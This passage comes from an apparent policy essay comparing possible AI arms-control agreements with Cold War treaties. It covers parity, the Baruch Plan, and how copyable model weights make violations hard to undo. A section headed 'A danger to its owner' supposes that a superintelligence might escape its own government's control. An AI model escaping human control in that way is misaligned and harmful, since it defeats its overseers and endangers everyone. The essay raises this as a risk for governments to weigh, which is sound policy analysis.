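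The American lead in AI, which Pimpale estimates at about seven months, is at least as serious a problem, because the two sides were more evenly matched in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe report that many scholars consider rough equality essential to arms control, and observe that China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it has caught up.

An article in War on the Rocks questions whether agreements must preserve parity, and its doubts have some support. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet about three-fifths the size of the American or British one. However, Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after its politics changed. The ABM Treaty also stopped restraining Washington once Russia could no longer keep up.

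The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a more worrying precedent. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected it because they thought it would make American nuclear dominance permanent. Beijing could see a limit that froze AI at today's levels in much the same way, and it would be hard to get Washington to accept one that let China catch up. These objections would probably prevent an agreement now, though perhaps not permanently. Vaynman's latest book argues that changes of leadership or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

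Software also makes violations harder to undo. When the Soviets demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar, they lost the head start that cheating had given them. A trained model is a file, so its owner can copy it and hide the copies. Destroying the data centre that produced the model would not remove them. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

An agreement could prevent the training of AI able to automate research. But if one government acquired such AI before the limits began, it would be too late to remove the capability by dismantling equipment, as the ABM Treaty required.

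### A danger to its owner

AI differs from missile defence in one way that favours restraint: a superintelligence might escape its government's control, which would make it less attractive to build in secret. A missile defence was a danger mainly to the rival. People near the planned Sentinel bases feared accidents, but nobody expected the interceptors to escape the government's control. In the invented example, halving the value of a decisive weapon from 100 to 50 lowers, from 89% to 33%, the chance of detection needed to deter a government from building it secretly. A government that was sure of the danger would not build superintelligence even if its rival did, so it would need a treaty only to stop others.

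This works only if leaders believe in the danger. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do, but several researchers in Hatz's review point out that there is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. A government confident that it could control its own superintelligence would fear only a rival's superintelligence.
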